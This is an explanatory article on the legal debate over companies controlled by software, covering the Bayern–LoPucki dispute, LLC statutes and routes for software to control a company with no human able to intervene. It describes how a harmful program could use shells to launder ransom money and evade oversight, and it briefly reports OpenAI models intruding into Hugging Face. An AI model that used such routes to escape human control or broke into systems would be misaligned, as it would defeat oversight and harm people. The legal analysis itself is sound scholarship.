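# Dangers of artificial intelligence as a reason to limit autonomous legal entities

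## What autonomous legal entities are and why AI is given as a reason to limit them

An autonomous legal entity is a company or other organisation that can own property, make contracts and go to court, and whose decisions are made by software without a human. The present debate began when the American law professor Shawn Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, suggested that a company without owners could be a useful legal structure for software that earns and spends money by itself. Some scholars and legislators have since argued that the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence are a reason to ban or restrict such entities. Others answer that legal status would add little to those dangers, or would make AI easier to hold to account.

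### Legal persons and companies

A legal person, or legal entity, is anything the law allows to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Humans are legal persons, and so are corporations, partnerships, trusts and government agencies. The law professor Lynn LoPucki (2018) points out in *Algorithmic Entities* that ships, animals and trees are not legal persons, at least in the United States. Computer programs are not legal persons either. The law treats a program as property, and it cannot own anything itself, such as money in a bank account.

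The law gives organisations this status largely for convenience. Suppose forty people pool their savings to buy a warehouse. If they own it jointly as individuals, a lender or buyer has to deal with all forty, and one member's death or bankruptcy can tie up the building for the rest. If a company owns it, the lender or buyer deals only with the company, and members can join or leave without changing who owns the building. The company's property is also separate from the members' own, so its lenders know which assets back the loan. An organisation doesn't need a mind for any of this. A legal person is something to which the law can assign rights and duties, and these can differ from one legal person to another.

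The debate centres on the limited liability company, or LLC, a flexible American form of company whose owners are called "members". Its rules come mostly from a private contract, the operating agreement, which settles who makes decisions, who receives the profits and who may change the arrangement later. Delaware's LLC statute declares a policy of giving "maximum effect to the principle of freedom of contract", which *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) cites in support of its proposals. The freedom matters because a contract can refer to almost any event that a court could later verify, including the output of a computer program. *Autonomous Organizations* (Bayern, 2021) compares a condition in a contract ("deliver the goods if supplies allow") to an if-statement in code, and treats an operating agreement that tells the company to do whatever a certain program decides as an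 extension of the same idea.

Under limited liability, a company's owners normally lose only what they put in. If an owner puts $20,000 into a company that then injures somebody and owes $100,000, the victim can take the $20,000 but not the owner's house or savings. Unless the company has insurance, the victim bears the other $80,000. A supporter of Delaware's plans for AI-run companies told the news site Spotlight Delaware that people form such companies so that owners are "not automatically liable" for the debts. Courts can still hold owners liable in some cases, including fraud.

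### Legal capacity and moral standing

The dispute over autonomous legal entities concerns private-law personhood, which means only the capacities to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Bayern calls this a "thin conception" of legal personhood and treats constitutional rights as a separate matter. It does not include the right to vote or marry. Whether an AI could be conscious, or could deserve rights as humans do, is a different question, though discussions of AI "personhood" easily shift to it.

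LoPucki's account is broader. American courts have held that companies have some constitutional protections, including freedom of speech and the right to spend money on political campaigns, and LoPucki argues that a program could use these once it controlled a company. The program would have these protections because companies have them, not because anyone had decided that it deserved them.

Bayern designed his proposal to work for a simple escrow program as well as for a machine with human-level intelligence, so that the law could apply without first settling what consciousness is. A person's view on whether AIs have moral claims therefore doesn't commit them to supporting or opposing autonomous entities.

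### Three arrangements that people call AI-run

Bayern's first essay used the example of software that manages a network of vending machines. The program can hire people to install and refill the machines, check that they have done the work and pay them. The same small business can take three legal forms, and an objection to one may not apply to the others.

**A company whose humans use AI.** The owner of fifty vending machines might buy a program that tracks sales, reorders snacks and pays a worker each time a machine is refilled. The owner chooses the sites, signs the leases and sets the program's spending limits. Much ordinary business already works this way, and its automated acts already bind the people concerned. *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of 'Autonomous Organizations'* (Bayern, 2021) describes a colleague who did not know what he earned and was due a rise through a bulk computer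 process. The university owed him the new salary even though possibly no human knew the figure.

In an **AI-run company**, an AI agent (an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with software tools, accounts or money) takes over the decisions as well. It picks the sites, negotiates the leases, sets the prices, and hires and fires the people who refill the machines. A company belongs in this class if an owner can still replace the agent, rewrite the operating agreement or close the business, even if the owner goes a year without checking on it.

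LoPucki uses the term **algorithmic entity** strictly, for an entity whose decisions are made by a program without human participation and where no human can still modify the program. It doesn't matter that a human wrote the program. The company meets this test if the founder gives the program control and then gives up every means of taking it back. The machines keep selling and the workers keep getting paid, but nobody in the company could stop the program if it began to stock something poisonous.

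No human inside the organisation can overrule the program, but regulators could still forbid the vending company to sell a product, and Bayern notes that the state could ask a court to dissolve the company, as with any LLC. The program would also have to be able to hire a lawyer, or have one on retainer from the start, because a company that fails to answer a lawsuit loses by default.

Bayern's own term, "autonomous organisation", is somewhat broader and means an organisation that can continue indefinitely without human involvement in its governance. An LLC whose members could change its rules only by a vote that would almost never pass would probably meet this definition. It might fail LoPucki's test, because some humans would keep a theoretical power over the program.

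### LoPucki and Bayern

LoPucki was a professor of law at the University of California, Los Angeles when he wrote *Algorithmic Entities*. He had earlier published a book on how American courts compete for large bankruptcy cases, and his article criticizes a similar competition among governments to sell company registrations, which he thinks leaves companies almost unregulated. Algorithmic entities are his most alarming example of what this competition leads to. He concludes that company law decides who or what may act as a legal person, and that "the survival of the human race may depend on recognition of that fact".

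Bayern teaches law at Florida State University and is a former software developer. Since 2014 he has argued that autonomous organisations are legally possible, and he regards them as useful and unlikely to be dangerous. In *Autonomous Organizations*, he puts "Dangers of Artificial Intelligence" under the heading "Apparent Problems That Aren't Really Problems". He does not claim the technology will be harmless, and he accepts that widespread use of such organisations would put pressure on existing law.

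LoPucki and Bayern disagree about how much danger follows from software controlling companies, but they agree on more than these lines suggest. LoPucki doubts one of Bayern's legal techniques but accepts another, and he argues that software could control many more kinds of company than Bayern had supposed. In LoPucki's sentence about survival, the "fact" he wants recognised is how much company law governs, and Bayern's work is his main evidence on that point. Bayern presents the sentence as a call to reject the premises of his own argument, which is not quite what it means in context.

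### The argument for limits

Written out in steps, the case for limiting autonomous entities because of the dangers of AI has five premises:

1. Advanced AI can cause grave harm.
2. Control of a legal entity adds to the harm an AI can do.
3. Removing the human from control adds more.
4. Legal limits on such entities would reduce the harm.
5. The cost of those limits is acceptable.

The premise that AI can cause grave harm is the least contested of the five, though LoPucki's evidence for it was thin. He cited warnings from Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking, and a survey of AI experts in which 31% of those who replied (170 of the 549 approached) expected human-level AI to turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. By 2026 critics could point to actual events. Florencia Pessarini, in *Milei y su plan de crear un «laboratorio de impunidad artificial»*, a report for the Spanish news agency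 EFE on an Argentine company bill, mentions the intrusion by OpenAI's models into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. This is better evidence than a survey, but the models belonged to OpenAI, a company under human management, and did not need a company of their own to break in. The episode supports the claim that AI agents can do damage, but it is not direct evidence that legal status makes the damage worse.

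Bayern's best-known reply is about how much a legal entity would add to the danger. If malicious AI takes over the world, Bayern writes, it is "unlikely to do it by buying houses". This is a fair answer to stories of robot conquest, but a weaker one to the cases that worry LoPucki, which begin with ordinary crime. A program can collect extortion money without a company, but it needs an identity to rent premises, open a bank account or deal with legitimate firms, and a company supplies one lawfully. The two sides disagree on the factual question of how large that advantage is, given the other identities a program might borrow or fake.

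Bayern and LoPucki also disagree about how much it matters that an entity has no humans. According to LoPucki, Bayern argues that a program already gets most of what it needs from one willing collaborator who is a legal person, so an entity without humans gives it little more. LoPucki replies that even a bad collaborator has some scruples and can go to prison, and that programs are far easier to copy than people.

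Some who fear autonomous entities and some who support them doubt that limits would work. LoPucki thinks the danger extreme but has almost no hope of a remedy, because a founder turned away by one government can register the company with another. Bayern wrote in an early article, which LoPucki quotes, that legislatures could "easily amend" the LLC statutes if they disliked the result. He later sounded less sure, and in the preface to his book he calls autonomous organisations "exceedingly difficult to prevent". Supporters of Delaware's proposal went further in Fortune (2026), arguing that any attempt at prohibition would fail and that it would be better to give AI systems a legal identity which courts can find and charge with damages. Difficulty of enforcement weakens the case for a ban, but it also casts doubt on the conditions that supporters would attach to permission, since an operator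 who can evade a ban can often evade those conditions too.

The harm done by limits depends on how useful autonomous entities would be. Bayern gives several examples of uses, most of which involve keeping a promise. A donor might want a charity to award grants by fixed criteria that no future trustee can override. A publisher might want to assure its authors that a program it cannot influence will license their work. In each case the entity is valuable because its founder cannot interfere, which is also what alarms LoPucki. LoPucki acknowledges that conventional charities often fail to carry out their donors' instructions and that an algorithmic one might be more trustworthy. A careless rule could do wider harm if it also applied to a vending-machine owner who merely lets a program reorder the snacks.

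An opponent of limits needs to refute only one of the five premises, but the rules that remain justified depend on which one. Someone who accepts that AI is dangerous but denies that companies make it more so has reason to regulate the AI system itself and leave company law alone. If a legal entity does add to the danger, there is reason to restrict every AI-run company, including one whose owner can step in. But if nearly all the added danger comes from the absence of a human, an owner who can actually intervene largely removes the objection, and the case for limits applies only to algorithmic entities.

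Legislators took up the question in 2026. Committees of Argentina's Congress discussed the company bill, and Delaware officials announced a draft law for companies managed by an AI agent, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026). The draft awaits the return of the state's lawmakers in January 2027.

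## How software can come to control a company under existing law

The legal routes by which a program could come to control a company start with a clause in the operating agreement that defers to the program. Bayern, Burri and colleagues (2017), in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, call the idea behind such a clause the "algorithm-agreement equivalence principle". The clause is easier to write than to keep in force, because the members of an LLC can ordinarily amend their agreement.

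### The company without members

Bayern's first solution was to have no members. A founder who wanted to set the vending-machine program free would take four steps:

1. File the usual paperwork for an LLC and become its only member.
2. Have the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it acts as the program determines.
3. Transfer to the LLC the computers, the vending machines and any rights in the software that an outsider could use against it.
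4. Withdraw, so that the LLC has no members at all.

Nobody doubts that one person can form an LLC, or that an LLC can own machines and copyrights. Lauren Scholz has argued that a contract which defers to an algorithm may be too indefinite for a court to enforce, and that would undermine the operating agreement that gives software control of the LLC. Bayern replies that American courts enforce far vaguer agreements, and that the founder can make the terms as precise as necessary.

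Most of the dispute concerns the founder's withdrawal. American LLC statutes provide for a company whose last member has gone, because members die and their heirs take time to organise. Bayern's *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2017) gives the example of a company that holds a wealthy family's assets. Its employees could carry on as normal while a separate process settled who the new members were, and he suspects that this would cause little controversy.

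The statutes differ on how long an LLC may go without a member. The Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law behind the statutes of more than twenty states, dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without one. New York allows 180 days "or such other period" as the operating agreement provides. Bayern argues in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that the 90 days are only a default rule, which applies unless the parties agree otherwise, so a founder can lengthen the period or remove the limit. The text of the uniform act supports him, because the 90-day limit is not on its list of rules that an operating agreement cannot override. Virginia's statute has no default time limit.

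Even if a court held that the company had dissolved, it would continue to exist during a phase called winding up. In this phase the company collects what others owe it, sells its property and pays its creditors, and it can still sue and defend itself in court. Winding up can take years, and Bayern points out that non-members may conduct it, so a program might stay in charge throughout. But winding up is meant to end the business, so a program that kept leasing new sites for vending machines would have trouble presenting the leases as a step towards closing down. Bayern and colleagues leave open how far a company in this phase could make new contracts.

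### Two companies that own each other

A founder can also give the company a member that is not human. The founder sets up two LLCs, A and B, with operating agreements that give the program control of all decisions. A then admits B as a member, B admits A, and the founder withdraws from both. Each company now has one member, which satisfies even a strict reading of the statutes, and neither has a human member.

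This is harder to do with ordinary corporations. Corporate statutes generally bar a subsidiary from voting the shares it holds in its own parent, because directors could otherwise use those shares to keep themselves in power. The typical LLC statute has no such rule, and the arrangement doesn't depend on votes in any case, because the operating agreements already specify who makes decisions.

LoPucki calls Bayern's claim about memberless companies "questionable" and cites blog posts against it by Matthew Scherer, a writer on the regulation of AI. But LoPucki accepts the argument from mutual ownership, and concludes that algorithmic entities are probably possible under the LLC laws of all or nearly all American states. Software could therefore still come to control a company even if the claim about memberless companies is wrong.

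Mutual ownership could let the program rewrite its own instructions. By default, the sole member of an LLC can rewrite its operating agreement, and here each company is the other's sole member and the program acts for both. This matters for the uses Bayern has in mind. For example, a donor who wanted a charity's criteria to stay fixed forever would also have to restrict amendments.

### Members who cannot interfere

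Restrictions on amendment can also be enough to give software control of a company that still has human members. Bayern notes that an operating agreement can contain "vetogates", a term from political science for the points at which opponents can stop a bill from becoming law. His extreme example is an LLC with 1,000 members. The founder picks them largely at random, from different places and walks of life, and pays each a small sum to join. Any new business decision or amendment needs 990 of them to take part and agree, but twenty are paid extra to vote no on everything.

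Eleven refusals are enough to block a change. To alter the program, ten of the twenty paid objectors would have to break their promise and all 980 other members would have to vote yes.

A founder would rarely need such extreme measures. Bayern thinks four people who favoured the project could achieve much the same result by requiring their unanimous consent to any interference with the program and contracting with one another not to interfere. Even a single-member LLC can have an amendment rule that its member is unlikely ever to satisfy, because the uniform act lets an operating agreement make amendments depend on an outsider's approval or some other condition. Without such a rule, a founder who stayed on as the only member and left the program alone could still change the agreement at any time and take the money.

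Human members create a risk that the paired companies avoid, because a member can ask a court to dissolve the company. Many LLC statutes let a judge do so when the company is deadlocked. Bayern reads the uniform act as barring an operating agreement from removing this power, so he relies instead on side contracts in which the members promise not to seek dissolution, and on judges' reluctance to order it. A New York appeals court showed that reluctance in 2010, when it held that deadlock justifies dissolution only if the company cannot operate under its agreement to achieve its purpose. A vending business that its software ran at a profit would probably survive that test. Still, any of the 1,000 members could bring the arrangement before a judge, and the founder could not know in advance which of these strangers might develop a grievance.

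### LoPucki's Delaware corporation

Bayern at first thought that software could not control an ordinary corporation, because corporation statutes require a board of human directors. LoPucki noticed that Delaware requires a board to manage the corporation "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or in the certificate of incorporation, the founding document filed with the state. To test this exception, he formed BA 230 Corporation, whose 2016 certificate provides that it has no board and that BA 230 LLC manages it instead. Delaware's Secretary of State granted the charter.

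The experiment is good evidence of what the registry will accept, since officials in the state that dominates American incorporation accepted a corporation with no human director on its papers. It is weaker evidence about software, because the clause names an LLC as manager and does not mention a program, which gave the officials no reason to consider whether a program could run the business. The grant of a charter also does not settle what would happen if a creditor challenged the arrangement. LoPucki bases his conclusion on the wording of the statute, other scholars' opinions and the grant itself, not on a court judgment.

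With the board eliminated, LoPucki can design a corporate version of mutual ownership, in which a parent corporation owns all the shares of a subsidiary and manages it, while the subsidiary manages the parent. The parent issues no shares, so it has no shareholders who could dismiss the program. However, a few courts have treated the founders of a corporation that never issued stock as its owners, so a founder might return and take control. To prevent this, LoPucki proposes using a shell company as the founder, which gives up any remaining claim and then dissolves.

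He finds that corporation and partnership law could also let software control a business. Under the Model Business Corporation Act, a template for state corporation law, shareholders may agree to abolish the board, and the only shareholder may be another company. Partnership law allows every partner to be a company, so a program that controlled two shell companies could control a partnership between them.

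These designs follow the statutes closely, but each additional shell company gives a judge one more thing to object to. Although Bayern recommends the technique and LoPucki warns against it, both arguments depend on it working, so their agreement on the law is weaker evidence than agreement between opponents usually is.

### Scherer's objections and Bayern's replies

*Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (Scherer 2018) develops the argument Scherer began in his blog posts against Bayern's reading of the LLC statutes. As Bayern reports it, Scherer starts from New York's definition of an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons" and infers that a company stops being an LLC when it loses its last member. He also takes the statute's references to members and managers, and its use of "him or her" for a manager, as signs that the legislature expected humans to be in charge.

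Bayern replies that definitions are not operative rules. The New York definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and a later section of the same statute sets out how an LLC may continue for a time with no members. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for the states, has told its drafters since 1953 to keep substantive rules out of definitions. The pronouns are weak evidence, because New York has for decades let one company manage another. The uniform act also lets a founder register an LLC before it has any members, so that the company is ready when its creator has a use for it.

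These replies show that an LLC can lack members for a while, but they are less conclusive on whether it can lack them indefinitely, as the zero-member company requires. A shelf company is expected to gain its first member, and a dead owner's company its next one. According to LoPucki, Scherer's view is that memberless LLCs can exist only for brief periods. Bayern and colleagues acknowledge that a founder who relied on such rules would be indefinitely preserving a situation that lawmakers meant to be temporary. In Bayern's favour, New York's "such other period" has no stated maximum, so a judge who wanted one would have to derive it from the statute's purpose.

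Scherer expects judges to do something of this kind, because courts sometimes refuse a literal reading that leads to an absurd result, and he considers a company with nobody in it absurd. Bayern writes that he would happily avoid a literal reading that had bad consequences, but he asks what the bad consequence is here. He imagines that an LLC run by a robot buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours find out about the robot and sue. It is unclear what wrong they have suffered or what a court should order. The seller could hardly expect to get the house back and keep the price.

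He adds that company law has accommodated unusual arrangements before. One-person companies are now common, but in 1938 the legal scholar Warner Fuller found that American statutes had almost never expressly authorised them. English judges had recognised such companies in *Salomon v. Salomon* in 1897, although Bayern and colleagues note that it was then commonly believed that the legislation had not intended them.

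This history is a fair answer to the complaint that a memberless company is strange. It is a weaker answer to worries about the absence of humans, because a one-person company still has a person whom a court can question. Bayern sets aside whether fraud, which requires human intent, would be too hard to police in software-run companies. The plaintiffs in his house example have also lost nothing. A judge would have a better reason to look for a way around the operating agreement if the case were brought by a supplier the company had cheated or a state official trying to shut it down.

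Bayern is more convincing when he asks where a judge would draw the line. A ruling against companies with no members would not affect one with thousands of members who can act only by unanimous vote. To rule against that company too, a judge would need some way to distinguish it from the many ordinary businesses whose founders deliberately made change difficult. The judge might do this case by case, by asking whether anyone could realistically intervene, but the LLC statutes offer little guidance on how to answer that question.

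In his 2019 defence of the technique, Bayern predicts how judges would rule but cites no judgment on a memberless LLC run by software. A favourable ruling in one state would probably be enough for his purposes, because other states normally leave a company's internal governance to the law of the state that chartered it. A founder could also name a false member and hope nobody checked, but that would be evading the law and has no bearing on what the law permits.

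Legislatures have given his reading some indirect support. Vermont created a type of LLC that may arrange its governance "in whole or in part, through blockchain technology" (a blockchain is a shared digital record that many computers maintain together). *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) reports that several states had recently changed their business law to accommodate businesses that operate entirely through computer code. Such laws make it harder to argue that putting software in charge of a company is inherently absurd. But the Vermont wording concerns how an LLC makes its decisions, and does not by itself permit an LLC to have no members.

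### Variants in Germany, Switzerland and Britain

Bayern and colleagues looked for similar openings in European company law as it stood in 2017 and found narrower ones. The closest they found to the zero-member company was Germany's *Kein-Mann-GmbH*, or "no-man company", which lawyers have argued about for a century. At least one person must form a GmbH, the German limited liability company, but it can later lose its only member, for instance when the owner dies and leaves the shares to the company itself.

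The jurist Max Hachenburg held in a 1915 article that a GmbH without members could persist indefinitely. Other scholars have considered such a company flatly illegal. The prevailing opinion is that it can exist, but only for a transitional period before it dissolves. One of the main objections to a permanent one has been that nobody is left to make its decisions, and Bayern and colleagues suggest that software could now make them. The suggestion is ingenious, but it answers only that objection. Some scholars also fear that a permanent GmbH without members would let founders evade the separate law on foundations. In addition, every GmbH must have a human director.

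Swiss law is more restrictive. A Swiss corporation or limited liability company must have at least one owner. It may not own all of itself, directly or through a subsidiary, because a company cannot vote its own shares and there would be nobody to vote at the annual meeting. This rules out the American method of mutual ownership. A program may still run the business day to day under a human director, but the director takes a considerable risk. A court might treat the handover as unlawful and hold the director liable for the program's decisions as if they were the director's own. A shareholder could reduce this risk by promising to cover the director's losses.

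The Swiss foundation looks more promising because it never has members. It is a fund dedicated to a purpose, which may be eccentric. Bayern and colleagues imagine a founder who does not trust future managers and wants software to preserve a digital library in perpetuity, much as the non-profit Internet Archive now does with human staff. A foundation could probably run such a system, but it would need a board of at least three human trustees and would remain under permanent government supervision, so it could not be an algorithmic entity in LoPucki's sense. A foundation that operated a program purely for its own sake might fail because it would have no beneficiaries.

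In Britain an ordinary company needs at least one human director, but a limited liability partnership (LLP) needs no directors. An LLP must have two members, but both can be companies, and they can agree privately to adopt a program's decisions as the partnership's own. This brings the program close to controlling the partnership while relying mostly on established law. If the two members are British companies, however, each must have a human director, so there are still humans one level above the partnership.

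Bayern and colleagues also consider a bolder version in which both members withdraw at the same time. British law makes a member personally liable for knowingly carrying on an LLP alone for more than six months, but here no member would remain. They do not expect the arrangement to last, because creditors could ask a court to wind the partnership up, nobody could authenticate its accounts, and the registrar could eventually strike it off. They think an LLP that keeps its two members is more likely to succeed, and they knew of no litigation over either technique.

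### Control with humans still in office

The requirement of a human director is a major obstacle to software control in these European examples, but less of one if the human merely follows instructions. LoPucki describes a large trade in nominee directors, people who hold the office for a fee and do as the client tells them. Their contracts typically let the client dismiss them at any time without giving a reason. He cites press reports of two people listed in company records as directors of more than 4,000 companies each. Almost every country legally requires directors to use their own judgment in the company's interest, but LoPucki argues that shareholders commonly dominate them.

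To hire such directors, a program would first need a legal entity of its own, but one would be enough. If two American LLCs that own each other bought a British company, they could meet the requirement for a human director by appointing a nominee who took instructions from the program. Whether a single state allows mutual ownership could therefore matter well beyond the United States.

Software can also gain control of a company without any change to its documents. Bayern and colleagues describe managers who begin by asking an AI system for analysis, then cite its answers to justify their decisions, and eventually stop questioning it. They compare such managers to a driver who has supervised a self-driving car for so long that he may fail to react in an emergency. Nobody has to withdraw or pay strangers to vote no, and the company may look conventional from outside. It is at most an AI-run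 company, since the managers can still legally overrule the system. The managers also keep their duty of care, but Bayern and colleagues expect that courts will need more than one dispute to work out what that duty requires of a manager who relies on a machine.

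## What a legal entity would give a harmful AI

A program that gained control of a company by one of these routes could use all the company's legal capacities. How much this would add to the danger depends on what the program could already do alone. LoPucki concedes that it could do "massive damage", such as shutting down people's computers, stealing and publishing confidential information, or seizing control of everyday devices connected to the internet. But he argues that without a company it could not take part effectively in lawful business or politics, and so could not build up wealth or deal with people in the open economy.

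LoPucki complains that neither science fiction nor the scholarly literature had seriously explained how an artificial intelligence would gain control over people. His own explanation starts with companies, which would let a program do business with people while shielding it from human regulation. Better access to lawful commerce would increase the damage the program could do.

### From ransom to spending

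LoPucki's main example is ransomware, software that locks people's data until they pay. Suppose such a program has collected $500,000 in bitcoin. It didn't need a company to commit the crime or receive the money, because anyone with the right digital key can spend bitcoin, and a program can hold a key. It could pay directly for anything whose seller accepts bitcoin from strangers. Bayern similarly observed in 2014 that software could now do business on its own account without a bank or a legal person behind it.

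According to LoPucki, the program would still need an identity to spend the money in the lawful economy. The table applies his argument to some actions the program might take.

| Aim | Without a company | With a company |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the ransom | Possible | Possible, but the company adds nothing |
| Rent a warehouse | The landlord has no tenant to name in the lease | The company is the tenant, and an employee can meet the landlord |
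| Get work done | The program pays people task by task | The company can also employ people on lasting contracts |
| Open a bank account | The program needs a false or borrowed identity | An employee applies in the company's name |
| Sue a supplier who cheats | The program has no standing in court | The company sues through a lawyer |

LoPucki adds that a program without an identity could not buy things on Amazon and have them shipped. This is his weakest example, because a helper paid in bitcoin could place the order and receive the package. The lease is a better example, because a landlord wants a tenant who will still owe the rent in the third year, and a helper could take on that obligation only by becoming the tenant.

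### A lasting identity

The program could rent the warehouse in the name of an invented person, but LoPucki argues that this requires fraud, so the program could never fully rely on the identity. Somebody might discover that the person doesn't exist or that the name belongs to someone else. People in business would also expect to meet the person from time to time. A program could instead set up any number of companies quickly and legally. Business people are used to dealing with companies and don't find it odd when one sends a different representative to the next meeting.

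Bayern is less concerned about such formalities. He remarks in a footnote to his book that nobody in the United States checks birth certificates when a buyer records the deed to a house, so a robot that listed itself as the owner might go unnoticed. He is probably right about the day of the sale, but LoPucki's argument is about the years that follow. If the owner named on the deed does not exist, the program could lose the house whenever a tax office or an insurer asks to speak to the owner, whereas a company that owns the house can send a lawyer.

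Part of LoPucki's 2018 argument is now out of date, because software can produce a convincing face and voice for a video call. An invented person can therefore make more appearances than he allowed for, but still cannot do anything that requires physical presence, such as walking through a warehouse with the landlord.

Companies also attract little attention as buyers. LoPucki cites a New York Times report that buyers used shell companies, which do little except hold assets, in three quarters of home purchases above $5 million in Los Angeles over three years. A company also does not have to show the seller its operating agreement, as Bayern notes in defence of his technique. The seller would have no particular reason to find out that software made the company's decisions. This durable and lawful identity probably adds more than anything else a company supplies, because the program would need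 it for nearly all the rest.

### Contracts, property and courts

A program without a company can trade as long as both sides deliver at once. It can buy an hour of computing, or hire somebody for a single task and pay when the work is done. Enforceable contracts matter more when one side has to trust the other for months. An employee paid at the end of the month wants somebody to sue if her salary doesn't arrive, and a lender wants the same if a loan isn't repaid.

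LoPucki expects that programs with companies could use their wealth to raise more in the capital markets. Without a company, a program with $500,000 of ransom money in bitcoin could spend only that amount. A company that owned a building worth $500,000 might borrow against it to buy another. But creditors could seize both buildings if the company failed to pay, and supporters of legal status see this exposure as an advantage.

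The most valuable property for a harmful program might be the computer it runs on. A program that hides on other people's machines depends on the owners not noticing it, and one that rents computing power can lose it if the supplier closes the account. In Bayern's design, the founder transfers the program's equipment to the company. An outsider who switched the program off would then be interfering with the company's property, and the company could call the police. Officials with a court order could still seize the machines.

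Access to the courts would probably help a harmful AI least. A company with criminal income has good reason to avoid lawsuits, because the other side can demand documents and ask who runs the business. Still, a supplier is less likely to keep the company's deposit and deliver nothing if it knows the company could sue. Criminals who deal only with one another don't have this protection.

### Bank accounts and the proceeds of crime

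LoPucki describes business in the criminal underworld as "complicated, risky, and inefficient", and he expects criminal programs to seek a way out of it, as human criminals do. Money laundering provides one by making the proceeds of crime look like lawful income. Shima Baradaran and colleagues, whom he cites, explain that shell companies are important at the layering stage, when launderers hide the source of money by moving it through a series of transactions. The ransom might pass through several companies as payment for services, so that it looks like ordinary revenue when it reaches the company that rents the warehouse.

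LoPucki imagines an even worse business of the same kind. A journalist had reported that some bitcoin enthusiasts talked of a brokerage for assassinations, run by software. In LoPucki's version, the program matches human killers with customers, hides behind an anonymous company and launders its fees through layers of other companies. The killings would not require a company, but a company would provide concealment and a place to put the profits.

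LoPucki contrasts the lawful company with the fraudulent human identity, but the contrast is less clear when a company opens a bank account. The bank will usually want to know which people own or control the company, and an algorithmic entity has no such people. If its employee admits this, the bank may well refuse. If the employee names somebody, the program is relying on a false statement about a human, which an investigator could expose just as she could expose a false identity card. When LoPucki wrote, most American states did not ask who owned a new company, which would make this fraud harder to catch.

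Cryptocurrency makes this obstacle less important because it lets software control wealth directly instead of through a bank account. Bayern thinks it may matter for autonomous systems for this reason. Direct control weakens LoPucki's claim that a program needs a company to accumulate wealth. But it also means that a company that every bank had turned away could still hold property and trade with anyone who accepted cryptocurrency.

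A program with $500,000 could also pay a human launderer, who would already have companies and bank accounts. LoPucki says that programs would use entities as other criminals already do. Laundering is therefore a serious use for a company, but the program would not need to control the company itself.

### Speech, politics and protection from the state

LoPucki thinks a program could also use a company's constitutional protections. His list includes free speech, political spending, privacy, freedom from unreasonable search and seizure, and equal protection of the laws.

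For companies in general, he can cite Supreme Court cases on most of these points:

- **Equal protection.** In *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886), the Court accepted that the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection applies to corporations.
- **Searches.** *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) extended the protection from unreasonable searches to corporations. In the same case, the Court refused to let a corporation withhold documents on the ground that they might incriminate it.
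- **Privacy.** *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986) recognised that a company can expect privacy inside its covered buildings. Dow nevertheless lost, because the government had only photographed its plant from the air.
- **Political spending.** *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) held that the government may not forbid corporations to spend money independently on election campaigns.

A program in control of a company could therefore use the ordinary legal defences of a business. It could often make inspectors get a warrant before searching a warehouse, and it could ask a court to strike down a regulation. These rights would slow an investigation but not make the company immune. Dow and Hale show the limits of what companies can keep from the state.

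None of these cases concerned a company without humans, so whether such a company would have the same rights is conjecture. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), a religious freedom case, the Supreme Court explained that the law gives corporations rights in order to protect the people associated with them. An algorithmic entity might have no such people. But the majority in *Citizens United* relied partly on the public's interest in hearing political speech whatever its source, which doesn't obviously depend on whether the speaker is human, although the same opinion also described corporations as associations of citizens.

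An AI-run company with a human owner would be in a stronger position than one without, because its lawyers could argue that restricting the company burdens the owner's rights, even if the owner had left every decision to the program. LoPucki's worry about politics therefore applies at least as well to companies with human owners.

Bayern thinks the basic capacities can be separated from the political ones, because political spending is not essential to legal personhood and different legal persons can do different things. A corporation cannot marry, for example, and two humans cannot merge. This argument is persuasive as advice to a legislature designing a new kind of legal person. It is less reassuring about Bayern's own technique, which puts the program inside an ordinary LLC. The program would then benefit from whatever constitutional rights LLCs have, unless a court held that this LLC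 was different. A legislature could not solve the problem by amending the LLC statute, because a statute cannot take away a right that the courts find in the Constitution.

A company would let a program pay openly for a political campaign and would give it constitutional grounds to challenge a law against doing so. Even without a company, the program could write political messages and post them under false names. LoPucki speculates that algorithmic entities might join the opposition to company law reform and so help preserve the rules that let them exist. Their influence would depend on how much money they had, and human-run companies with an interest in the same rules already spend money on politics.

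### Whether a program could earn its living

In his darker predictions, LoPucki assumes that a program could keep a business going. His evidence in 2018 was that programs had beaten the best human players at chess, Go and the quiz show Jeopardy!, and that most commentators thought equally sophisticated programs could run profitable companies. These commentators had suggested businesses in data storage, bicycle rental and online gambling, as well as competitors to Uber and Airbnb.

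The inference from games to business is weak because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, while a bicycle-rental firm has to deal with stolen bicycles, worn brakes and customers who dispute the bill.

Later experiments tested the ability to run a business more directly. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the AI testing company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The model chose the stock and set the prices, while humans did the physical work. It found suppliers for unusual requests, but customers talked it into discounts, it sold metal cubes below cost, and the shop lost money. Andon Labs also built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for months. In the original tests in early 2025, the best model finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the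 one human who tried it. But even the best models had runs in which they misread a delivery date or forgot an order and never recovered.

These results show that a program could sometimes make a profit but could not yet be relied on to keep making one. They are poor evidence about the models of late 2026, which are much more capable. They are also weak evidence about crime, because the model in Anthropic's office was running a lawful business and trying to please its customers, who could talk it into bad deals.

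Cost was a larger obstacle when LoPucki wrote than it is now. He thought a simple program could run on a computer worth a few hundred dollars and support itself within months, but would fail once circumstances changed. His example of a more adaptable program was Watson, the IBM system that won at Jeopardy!, which had cost an estimated $900 million to $1.8 billion to develop. A founder would need only a modified copy, and LoPucki estimated that a machine able to run it would cost $500,000 to $1 million. These costs have fallen, as he expected, and anyone can now rent access to far more versatile models by the month.

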